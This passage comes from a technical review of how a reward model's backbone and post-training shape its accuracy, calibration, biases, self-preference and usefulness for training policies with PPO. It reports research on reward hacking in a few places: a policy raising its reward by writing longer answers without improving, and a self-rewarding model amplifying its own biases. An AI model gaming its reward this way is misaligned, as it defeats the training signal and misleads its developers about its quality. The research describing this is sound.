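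Malik and colleagues made the same comparison with much more preference data. They combined the Tülu and Skywork mixes, about 350,000 preference pairs in total, and tested on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25% in most domains. They also included pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Backbone | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
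|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
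| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Post-training helped here too, but SFT added only 3.3 points, and scores after DPO and reinforcement learning were slightly higher than after SFT. A reward model built on Meta's Instruct model scored 4.6 points higher than one built on Tülu's SFT checkpoint, whereas in the earlier study it scored one point lower. The two backbones share a pretrained network, so their different post-training recipes are the most likely cause of the gap.

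Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities gained in post-training carry over to the reward model. The mathematics scores suggest that earlier abilities do too. The reward model built on pretrained Qwen scored 7.1 points higher than the one built on pretrained Llama, and post-training widened the gap to 9.9, so most of Qwen's advantage existed before its post-training and must come from pretraining or architecture. This result is somewhat fragile because the domain has only 183 questions, which makes 7.1 points a difference of 13 questions. Also, when Malik and colleagues trained only on the Tülu mix, their best reward models on Qwen Instruct and Llama Instruct scored almost the same (64.5 and 63.9).

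Safety scores, by contrast, fell from 89.8 to 86.0 between Tülu's SFT and DPO checkpoints, and from 83.1 to 79.8 between pretrained Qwen and Qwen Instruct. In this domain, the correct answer declines at least part of a request and the three wrong answers comply with it, so a lower score means that the reward model preferred compliance more often. If preference tuning makes a language model more likely to comply, a reward model built on it might inherit a preference for compliance.

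The rest of the data make this reading doubtful. With the Tülu mix alone, the safety score was 81.1 on the SFT checkpoint and 81.3 on the DPO checkpoint. With the Skywork mix alone, it rose from 88.0 to 90.4. The drop in the Tülu lineage appears only when the two mixes are combined. Training settings also affect the safety score more than the stage does. A reward model built on Qwen Instruct scored 88.0 after one pass through the Tülu mix and 78.4 after two. A difference of three or four points between backbones is hard to interpret when the number of passes can change the score by almost ten.

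### Why the studies disagree about preference tuning

Ahrabian and colleagues found that preference tuning made a backbone worse for reward modeling, while Malik and colleagues found almost no effect. The amount of preference data probably explains part of this difference. A reward model trained on only a few thousand comparisons has to rely on what its backbone already encodes, so differences between backbones remain large. Training on 350,000 comparisons can make up for much of what a weaker backbone lacks. Consistent with this, the gain from SFT was smaller with more data, although the two benchmarks have different scales, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

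Results from the separate mixes support this explanation. On the Tülu mix alone, the average was 63.5 for the SFT checkpoint, 62.0 after DPO and 62.5 after reinforcement learning. On the Skywork mix alone, it fell from 66.7 to 66.0 and then 65.2. These declines are much smaller than the earlier study's, and they disappear when the mixes are combined.

These differences between checkpoints may also be a by-product of how Malik and colleagues chose which runs to report. They trained reward models with several learning rates, numbers of passes and random seeds, and their tables give the best run for each backbone and dataset. They did most of the early tuning on the SFT checkpoint. The best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few even if the backbones are equally good, so the extra tuning could easily have raised the SFT checkpoint's score by a point. Ahrabian and colleagues tuned every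 backbone equally and picked the final weights by accuracy on separate validation data, which is fairer. But they give only one result per backbone and don't indicate how much a second run would differ.

The benchmarks also emphasize different skills. RewardBench's reasoning category is mostly code, while RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for code. The RewardBench 2 mathematics score rose from 57.9 to 62.8 between Tülu's SFT and DPO checkpoints. Preference tuning might therefore have made the backbone worse at judging code but not mathematics, in which case both studies could be right.

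An instruction-tuned backbone is a better starting point than a pretrained one, especially when there is little preference data. Whether a developer takes the checkpoint from before or after DPO matters less, and almost all the evidence on this choice comes from one recipe, Tülu 3.

### What accuracy says about preferences

A reward model's accuracy is good evidence that it uses its backbone's knowledge. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the scores of their 40 backbones on several ordinary benchmarks correlated with reward model accuracy at 0.8 or more. A regression using the number of parameters and scores on four benchmarks (two for coding, one for toxic language and one for following instructions) predicted accuracy to within 3.2 points on average.

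They then looked for a link to pretraining. Developers rarely disclose their pretraining text, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to a million documents from GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Adding these measurements to the regression reduced its average error to 1.7 points. Familiarity with certain kinds of text seems to help predict how good a reward model will be. The measurements can't prove that the text itself is responsible, because a more capable model assigns a higher probability to most documents.

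A reward model's preferences are distinct from its ability, and measuring accuracy may not reveal them at all. Suppose a reward model usually scores better answers 2 points above worse ones, but adds 0.5 to any answer that flatters the user. The bonus would reverse very few comparisons, so accuracy would hardly change. A policy trained on the scores would still learn to flatter, because flattery would add 0.5 to its score on every prompt. Accuracy might even rise if the raters who labeled the benchmark also liked flattery. The reward models built from the final two Tülu checkpoints had the same average of 68.7, but their biases may still differ.

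The "ties" domain of RewardBench 2 comes closer to measuring preferences. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," have many equally good answers. A reward model loses points if it scores any wrong answer above a right one, or if the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring right answers exceeds the margin between right and wrong answers. Strongly preferring "red" to "green" has no basis in quality, so it's the kind of arbitrary preference a backbone could pass on.

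Post-trained backbones did much better on this domain. The score rose from 54.1 with pretrained Llama to 76.4 with Llama Instruct, and from 71.1 to 87.6 with Qwen. In the Tülu series it rose to 60.6 after SFT and 64.0 after DPO, then fell to 62.8. Post-training may have made the networks less arbitrary in judging equally good answers, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The published score combines the two effects and covers only 102 prompts, but the gains are large enough to suggest that post-training does more than add biases.

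### Pretrained and post-trained models as judges

Prompting checkpoints to act as judges avoids reward model training, which could make the checkpoints harder to compare. However, a pretrained model follows grading instructions poorly, so it may give bad verdicts even if it can distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt avoids part of this difficulty. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3 4B Base a few examples and had it answer a question, then predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions scored 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50 on three benchmarks, well above random guessing, though the model was often overconfident. The team left out any response that didn't follow the scoring format,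 which is the failure that would hurt a pretrained judge most.

Brief training on 160 distinct examples then raised the three figures to 0.75, 0.61 and 0.61, while answer quality stayed the same or improved slightly. Zhang and colleagues argue that so little data could only have brought out an ability that pretraining had already created. They repeated the full comparison on Llama 3 8B Base.

The argument is plausible. If a pretrained network already encodes something close to a chatbot judge's standard of quality, a reward model could inherit that standard from pretraining, without any preference tuning of its backbone. But there are two reasons for caution. The target was the judgments of GPT-5.4, a post-trained model, so a high score reflects agreement with that model's particular preferences as well as with its sound judgments. Recent pretraining text also includes a lot of chatbot writing,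 so a network with no post-training of its own may still have absorbed some effects of other models' post-training.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training also changes how confident a model is in its verdicts. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has a plot showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves.

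Calibration is important for a judge whose probabilities serve as a reward. A pretrained judge might give a 70% probability that answer A is better, while its post-trained version gives 97% for the same pair. Both choose A, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts the first probability into a reward difference of 0.85 and the second into 3.48. If the preference for A reflects an inherited bias, overconfidence makes that bias about four times as large in training.

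Later studies have found that neither testing without the chat format used in training nor the language of the question explains why post-trained models appear overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways, with and without the chat template. Instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than pretrained ones each time. (They're also more confident in an answer presented as their own, which is related to self-preference.) *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language it tested, including languages that the tuning data probably didn't contain.

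SFT alone is enough to make a model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence in public instruction-tuned models whatever dataset their developers had used. In its experiments fine-tuning several pretrained models on Tülu 3's SFT data, label smoothing reduced calibration error on a standard multiple-choice test with almost no loss of accuracy. Label smoothing changes the loss by giving a little of the target probability to tokens other than the correct one. The data stayed the same, so part of the overconfidence must come from the training objective.

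*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared pretrained Mistral 7B with versions of the same model after SFT alone and after both SFT and DPO. It measured the models' confidence in the meaning of their free-form answers rather than in multiple-choice selections. Nearly all the pretrained models it examined were well calibrated by this measure, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but post-training could break that calibration.

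The same work also found that pretrained models lose their calibration on mathematics when they reason before answering. Developers often ask a judge to explain its thinking before it gives a verdict, so a pretrained judge used this way may lose the advantage it has when it answers immediately.

All these studies measured calibration on questions with known answers. The results probably apply to judges, since choosing between answers A and B resembles a two-option multiple-choice question. But a judge often compares qualities such as tone and usefulness, which have no answer key. The results do show that comparing the strength of two checkpoints' preferences can be misleading. A post-trained judge may seem more biased than its pretrained version because it has new preferences, or because it expresses the same ones with more confidence.

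### Reading a reward from a model's own probabilities

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to get a reward directly from a language model, with no grading prompt and no further training. Every preference in this reward comes from the model itself, whereas an LLM judge's verdict also depends on the wording of its prompt, and a reward model also depends on its preference data. The method is therefore an extreme case of inheritance.

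It starts from the logits, which are the numbers that the output layer assigns to every token before they become probabilities. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ a possible next token and $f(s,a)$ its logit, the probability is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{f(s,a')}}$$

In reinforcement learning, the Q-value is the total reward expected from an action and everything that follows it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain some behaviour, assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was good at earning that reward. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary next-token training solves one version of this problem, with the logits as the Q-values.

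To get the reward for a single token, they subtract the value of everything that comes after it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the value of a piece of text is $V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{f(s,a')}$. The reward for token $a_h$ at position $h$ is then

$$r(s_h, a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

When the rewards for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ are added up, each $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first:

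$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so answers can be compared by the logarithm of the probability that the model would write each one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.10 and another 0.04, their rewards differ by 0.92, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first a 71% chance of being preferred. Li and colleagues say that an answer common in the training data will therefore get a high reward. Christian and colleagues saw a similar preference for common words in reward models trained on human comparisons.

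The theory assumes that the people who wrote the training text were experts maximizing the reward that developers care about. This is reasonable for carefully written SFT examples but much less so for text scraped from the web. The theory's guarantee is also weak for long answers. It bounds the error in the predicted preference by half the answer's length in tokens times the model's largest error in any token's log probability. For a 500-token answer, the bound is useful only if that largest error is below 0.004.

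On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the method got 70.2% of comparisons right, against 70.1% for Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the same language model whether one answer was better than the other gave 61.4%. But the language model was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose probabilities reflect Alibaba's post-training as well as its pretraining, so the result can't establish that a good reward exists in a model that has only been pretrained.

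In their experiments, Li and colleagues also modified the derived reward by giving later tokens less weight, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence what follows. On RM-Bench, each token counted for 7% less than the one before it, down to a minimum weight of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token answer carry about half the total weight. With unequal weights, the $V$ terms no longer cancel. This matters because next-token training doesn't determine $V$, since adding the same number to every logit at one position changes $V$ but not the probabilities. The success on RM-Bench is therefore evidence that the modified formula is useful, but not quite evidence for the theorem.

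A second experiment did use a model without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, as both the policy and the source of the reward. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In theory, a second round would add nothing, because the trained policy is already the best one for its own reward. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of training could also amplify biases, since a model would reward itself for whatever fits its learned patterns, including false or harmful statements.

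Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that rewards computed from token probabilities depend more on superficial wording than scores from a scoring head do. They also generalize worse, even when both kinds of reward model start from the same language model and train on the same data. A preference that shows up in a backbone's probabilities may therefore be weaker, or absent, in the scores of a reward model built on it.

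### A social bias followed through SFT and DPO

Post-training changes more than ability. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, 2025) followed a harmful bias through the stages of training in 16 models. These came from four networks, two sizes of Pythia and two of the original Llama, each in four versions: pretrained, after SFT, after DPO applied directly to the pretrained network, and after SFT followed by DPO. All the DPO runs used the same three preference datasets, so the design can separate the effect of SFT from that of the pretrained network.

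In the first test, Ovalle and colleagues gave the models 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and used a classifier to label the continuations. They compared how often the text was negative about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people and about men and women described in binary terms. The first four columns of numbers below show the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

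The second test used the implicit reward, which is the log ratio of the probabilities assigned by the model after DPO and by the checkpoint where DPO started. The team took 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that were identical except for the group they described, and counted how often the sentence about the gender-diverse group got the higher reward. With no bias, this would happen 50% of the time.

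| Network | Gap, pretrained | Gap, SFT | Gap, DPO only | Gap, SFT then DPO | Stigma preferred, DPO only (%) | Stigma preferred, SFT then DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 | 57.7 | 50.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 83.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 74.4 | 91.5 |

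In text the models generated, the gap was larger for every network when DPO followed SFT than when DPO was applied directly to the pretrained model. In Llama 13B, SFT alone tripled the gap. This is good evidence that post-training can create or strengthen a bias that was small after pretraining. Ovalle and colleagues suggest this may happen because some of the preference data contain insults and stigmatizing remarks, and SFT trains only on the preferred answers, without rejected answers for contrast. They did not try to separate the effects of the data from those of existing biases.

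The implicit rewards are less consistent. Running SFT before DPO lowered the preference for stigmatizing sentences in three networks but raised it sharply in Llama 13B. The three figures may be lower because the implicit reward divides by the starting model's probability, so it measures only what DPO changed. If SFT has already made a stigmatizing sentence more likely, DPO needs to raise its probability less, and the reward shows a weaker preference even though the model writes more negative text. A reward model with a scoring head doesn't divide by a starting model's probability, so its backbone's bias could affect its scores directly.

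Ovalle and colleagues also checked whether the starting checkpoint's bias predicted which sentence the implicit reward would favour. It did in the Llama models, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.21. In the Pythia models the correlations ran from −0.37 to about zero, which suggests that DPO partly corrected the bias. The highest correlation, 0.21, accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the evidence that biases pass from the starting model into the implicit reward is weak and depends on the model family.

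### Values at each stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B Instruct allows a broader look at values because the Allen Institute published its checkpoints and the training data for every stage. It went through SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. Researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 questions, each of which set two values from a list of 265 against each other. An LLM judge rated how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the values from these comparisons.

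The ranking of values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during the reasoning SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewarded only answers a program could check, which may be why it had so little effect on values. The pretrained model readily complied with harmful requests. SFT, which included data written for safety, moved values such as responsiveness to trauma up the ranking. DPO then moved them back down and raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom.

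This matches the fall in safety between Tülu's SFT and DPO checkpoints in Malik and colleagues' combined runs, and makes it somewhat more believable. Still, much of the movement in Olmo's ranking may come from a change in how often the model refuses. For many of the safety-related values, the example answers the judge treated as most favourable were refusals, so a model that refuses more often will seem to have changed dozens of values at once. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes in values were still related to refusal, but less closely.

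Reward models may not change in the same way as policies when trained on the same data. In another run on the Olmo SFT checkpoint, the researchers applied DPO with Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which the preferred answer tends to be the safer of the two, but the model became less safe. This is probably because even the preferred answers were less safe than what the checkpoint would have written by itself, so training pulled it towards them. A reward model only scores answers, so training on the same pairs would teach it to favour the safer one.

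## Reward models scoring text from their own backbone

When a developer trains a policy with a reward model from the same lineage, nearly everything the reward model scores is text that its own backbone could have written and would give a high probability. If the scoring head's output still partly depends on that probability, the reward model will rate the policy's answers higher than their quality warrants. Two groups have looked for this self-preference in trained reward models, and their results do not fully agree.

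### Ranking answers from eight language models

Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 chat prompts from eight language models and scored every answer with each of their reward models. They then ranked the eight answers to each prompt by score, because ranks can be compared across reward models, and averaged each language model's ranks over all the prompts.

The eight answers to a prompt differ in quality, so the study compares how different groups of reward models rank the same answers. Suppose reward models built on Qwen give Qwen's answers an average rank of 3.1, while those built on Llama give them 3.5 (these numbers are made up). The quality of the text can't explain the difference of 0.4, because both groups scored identical text. In comparisons of this kind, reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own backbone's answers slightly higher than the other two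 groups did, and the effect was statistically significant.

The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference mix ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mix did. This is expected, because the Tülu mix contains answers sampled from Tülu's SFT checkpoint, and the later Tülu models had learned from the mix to write the kind of answer labelled as better in it. To separate the two influences, Malik and colleagues grouped the reward models by training data and compared backbones within each group. The reward models still favoured text from their own backbone, so the training data can't be the only cause.

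Comparing Qwen with Llama can't show which stage of training self-preference comes from. Reward models built on Tülu and on Llama Instruct, however, ranked Tülu's answers differently even though the two backbones share a pretrained network, so the likely source is the backbones' post-training. Malik and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, and the effect is small, but this is one of the few results on the subject that points to a particular stage of training.

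The ranks show that reward models disagree about a text, but not which one is right. A group that ranks Qwen's answers higher may be overrating them, or the other groups may be underrating them. The preference could also come from shared gaps in knowledge, not just style. If Qwen has a fact wrong, its answer will contain the error, and a reward model built on Qwen may miss it and still rank the answer highly.

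### Measuring how typical a text is of one model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a measure that doesn't depend on who wrote the text. They tested whether a reward model's scores rise as a text becomes more typical of a particular language model. Their study, which also covers biases such as length and sycophancy, uses five public reward models:

| Reward model | Backbone | Developer |
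|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork (V2 series) |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | Qwen3 8B | Skywork (V2 series) |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork (V2 series) |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Allen Institute for AI (from the RewardBench 2 study) |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 large | OpenAssistant |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different backbones, which makes them useful for studying inheritance. DeBERTa is an older kind of network, designed to analyse text rather than generate it. The reward model built on it is also weak, with 26.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2, barely above guessing.

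To measure how typical an answer is of a language model $m$, Fein and colleagues start with the log probability that $m$ gives the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_{t} \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They divide by bytes because models split text into tokens differently, so a figure per token would not be comparable across models. This number alone says little about style, since a plain, predictable sentence is likely under every model. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median of the same quantity over a panel of other language models:

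$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

The panel-relative cross-entropy is a model's log probability per byte for an answer minus the panel's median. If the model's value is −0.50 and the median is −0.62, the difference is +0.12, which means the model gives each byte a probability about 13% higher, on average, than a typical panel member does. A negative value would mean that the answer reads less like this model's writing than like the others'.

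The panel had ten instruction-tuned models (three Gemmas, three Llamas and four Qwens), including every reward model's backbone except DeBERTa. The texts were 4,800 answers from 24 language models to 2,400 prompts from real conversations, with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. For each pair of reward model and panel model, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the reward and $\Delta s_m$, which is 1 if the two rank the texts identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

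The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the reward ranking is associated with the measure, about 1% on average and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases. Significant correlations remained when Fein and colleagues changed the statistic, the panel or the unit of length.

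### Whether the reward model's own backbone stands out

Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards the style of its own backbone may give a policy inflated rewards. Their appendix gives the correlation for every pairing, so readers can check these reward models for such a bias. The table shows the correlations with four of the ten language models, including all three backbones in the panel. Bold marks the reward model's own backbone.

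| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.25 | **0.19** | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | **0.06** | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | **−0.05** |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.27 | **0.11** | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has the highest correlation in every row, although it is not the backbone of any of the reward models. Llama 3.1 comes second for the two Llama reward models, but also for Skywork-Qwen 8B, whose own backbone comes fourth.

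Comparing reward models within the same column of the table, as Malik and colleagues did with ranks, also shows no sign of inheritance. Of the two 8B Skywork models, the one built on Llama has a 0.02 higher correlation with Llama-like text, which is within the margin of error. Its correlation with Qwen3-like text is also 0.02 higher, though inheritance would predict a lower one. The smallest Skywork model has the lowest correlation with its own backbone of any reward model in the table.

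Preference data seem to matter more than the backbone. The two 8B Skywork models share a training pipeline but not a backbone, and their correlations differ by 0.05 on average across the ten language models. Skywork-Llama and AllenAI-Llama share a backbone family but not preference data, and their correlations differ by 0.09. They differ most on text typical of the Llama 2 chat models, which Skywork-Llama penalizes (−0.18 and −0.21), while AllenAI-Llama's correlations are close to zero. Strong inheritance would produce the opposite pattern, but each comparison uses only one pair of reward models, and the two developers' training settings also differed.

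Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour the styles of models whose answers appear often in preference data, but this can't be the whole explanation. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model was released in 2023, before Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so it can't have been trained on Qwen2.5's answers, yet its correlation with Qwen2.5 7B is 0.18. Text typical of Qwen2.5 probably has other properties, such as structure or length, that many reward models favour whichever model wrote it. Prompted judges may behave similarly, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable premium for a model's own text.

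The measure has weaknesses that could hide a small inherited preference. For Qwen3 8B, three of the nine models in the comparison panel are also Qwens, so a preference for the whole family would partly cancel out. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, but training a policy depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues raise this problem for length, where a correction that worked on pooled data failed within prompts, but they did not repeat the style analysis that way.

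These weaknesses may explain why Malik and colleagues found that reward models favor text from their own backbone, while Fein and colleagues' tables don't show this preference. The amount of training may also explain the difference. Skywork's V2 models were trained on far more preference pairs than Malik and colleagues' reward models, and more preference data narrowed the gap between Christian and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models. But AllenAI-Llama, one of Malik and colleagues' reward models, has a lower correlation with Llama-like text than either 8B Skywork model. The safest reading is that reward models slightly prefer their backbone's text, though not enough for every test to detect, and that a shared preference for certain styles has a larger effect.

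### Training a policy with a reward model from another checkpoint

A slight preference could still matter during reinforcement learning, which applies the same scores many thousands of times. The relevant evidence is Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, in which a reward model built on the policy's own checkpoint beat a more accurate one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table groups the full set of 17 reward models and gives two measures of their usefulness. The PPO column gives the policy's average score on nine tasks after training, compared with 54.1 before. For the best-of-16 column, the untrained policy wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one.

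| Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT or final) | Tülu mix, or Tülu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork mix | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu mix, or Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu mix with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

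In the first row, the reward model's accuracy made almost no difference to the policy's performance. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark trained the policy as well as one that scored 68.7. The most accurate reward model, built on Llama Instruct, did about as well (54.5 against 54.2) as one that was trained on flipped labels and scored below chance on the benchmark.

Three of the reward models used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The two that started from Tülu's SFT checkpoint raised the policy's score to 59.5 and 60.3, and the 0.8 difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise. The one that started from Llama Instruct raised it to 56.4, so changing only the starting checkpoint cut the improvement by more than half. Like the lean in the rankings, this drop seems to come from the backbones' post-training.

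The reward model's starting checkpoint doesn't have to match the policy's exactly. Two reward models in the first row started from Tülu's final checkpoint, after DPO and reinforcement learning, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. But all 17 reward models descend from Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated. They therefore couldn't test what happens when the pretrained networks differ.

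### Why the mismatched reward models did worse

Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may explain part of the benefit of matching. It's not obvious how, because PPO learns from differences between the policy's own answers to a prompt, so a bonus that applies equally to everything in the policy's style cancels out. Style could still matter if a reward model favored Llama Instruct's writing. It would give higher scores to whichever of the policy's answers resembled that writing, and the policy would learn to imitate the style instead of improving at the tasks. Nobody has tested this, and the preference that Malik and colleagues measured seems small for such an effect.

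A lack of shared knowledge between the reward model and the policy doesn't explain the results well, though Meta matched the Llama 2 reward models to the chat model to avoid it. If the Llama-based reward models couldn't judge the Tülu policy's answers, they should have done badly at picking the best of 16, but they did better than any of the other reward models. The problem appears only when their scores are used for training.

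The size of the differences between scores may be the reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a given policy would write to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

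Suppose two reward models rank a policy's four answers correctly, one with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the other with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second model's scores have 100 times the variance. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average for the prompt, so the first model provides a very weak training signal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. All else equal, a hundredfold drop in variance makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

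Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten would raise their variance without adding information, so Razin and colleagues first put their reward models on a common scale. Variance can still be low after this step, because a reward model may separate good text from bad clearly in general but give nearly the same score to all the answers a particular policy tends to write. The same reward model may give widely spread scores to another policy's answers. Razin and colleagues proved that, as a result, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy.

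Picking the best of 16 answers requires only ranking them correctly, however close their scores are, so low variance would explain why the Llama-based reward models did so well at selection and so badly in PPO. Malik and colleagues also reran PPO with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the performance gap remained. Weakening the penalty this much has much the same effect as enlarging the scores by half, so the result rules out a small difference in reward scale as the explanation, but not a large one.

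*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives clearer evidence for training a reward model on the policy's own text than for building it from the policy's checkpoint. Razin and colleagues built five reward models from the same SFT version of Pythia 2.8B that served as the policy, and varied the share of training pairs that the policy had written. Reward variance was 0.314 when the policy had written none of the pairs and 0.630 when it had written all of them. Since the backbone never changed, the data alone doubled the variance. They also tested a perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately compressed scores, and the true reward, for which another reward model stood in. Across all seven, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's real improvement after one pass of training, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28.

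This could explain the second row of the PPO table, because the Tülu mix contains the SFT checkpoint's own answers, while the reward models in that row were trained only on Skywork's pairs. It is less clear how a shared checkpoint would raise the variance when the data stay the same. Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The one built on Gemma 2B had the highest variance for every policy, although none of the policies was a Gemma model. Training with it also produced the largest increase in the scores it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so the policies' true quality did not improve to match.

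The Llama-based reward models may instead have been easier to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training a series of reasoning models, compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a single policy. A higher RewardBench score did not reliably produce a better policy. Vulnerability to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without writing better answers, mattered more. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. Choosing among 16 ordinary answers leaves little room for reward hacking, so it would also fit the finding that the Llama-based models were good at selecting answers but poor for training.

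The reward recorded during training could distinguish the two explanations. Low variance would make the policy's reward rise slowly, whereas hacking would make it rise quickly while performance on the tasks stalled.

### Evidence from other policies

Malik and colleagues trained only one policy, so the problem may lie in the Llama-based reward models rather than in their mismatch with the policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with the same reward models would settle this. If the mismatch is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should then perform better than the others.

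*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to such a test. It proposes a new kind of reward model and compares it with existing ones by training four policies with PPO. The table shows the change in each policy's average score over 20 benchmarks for four of the existing reward models.

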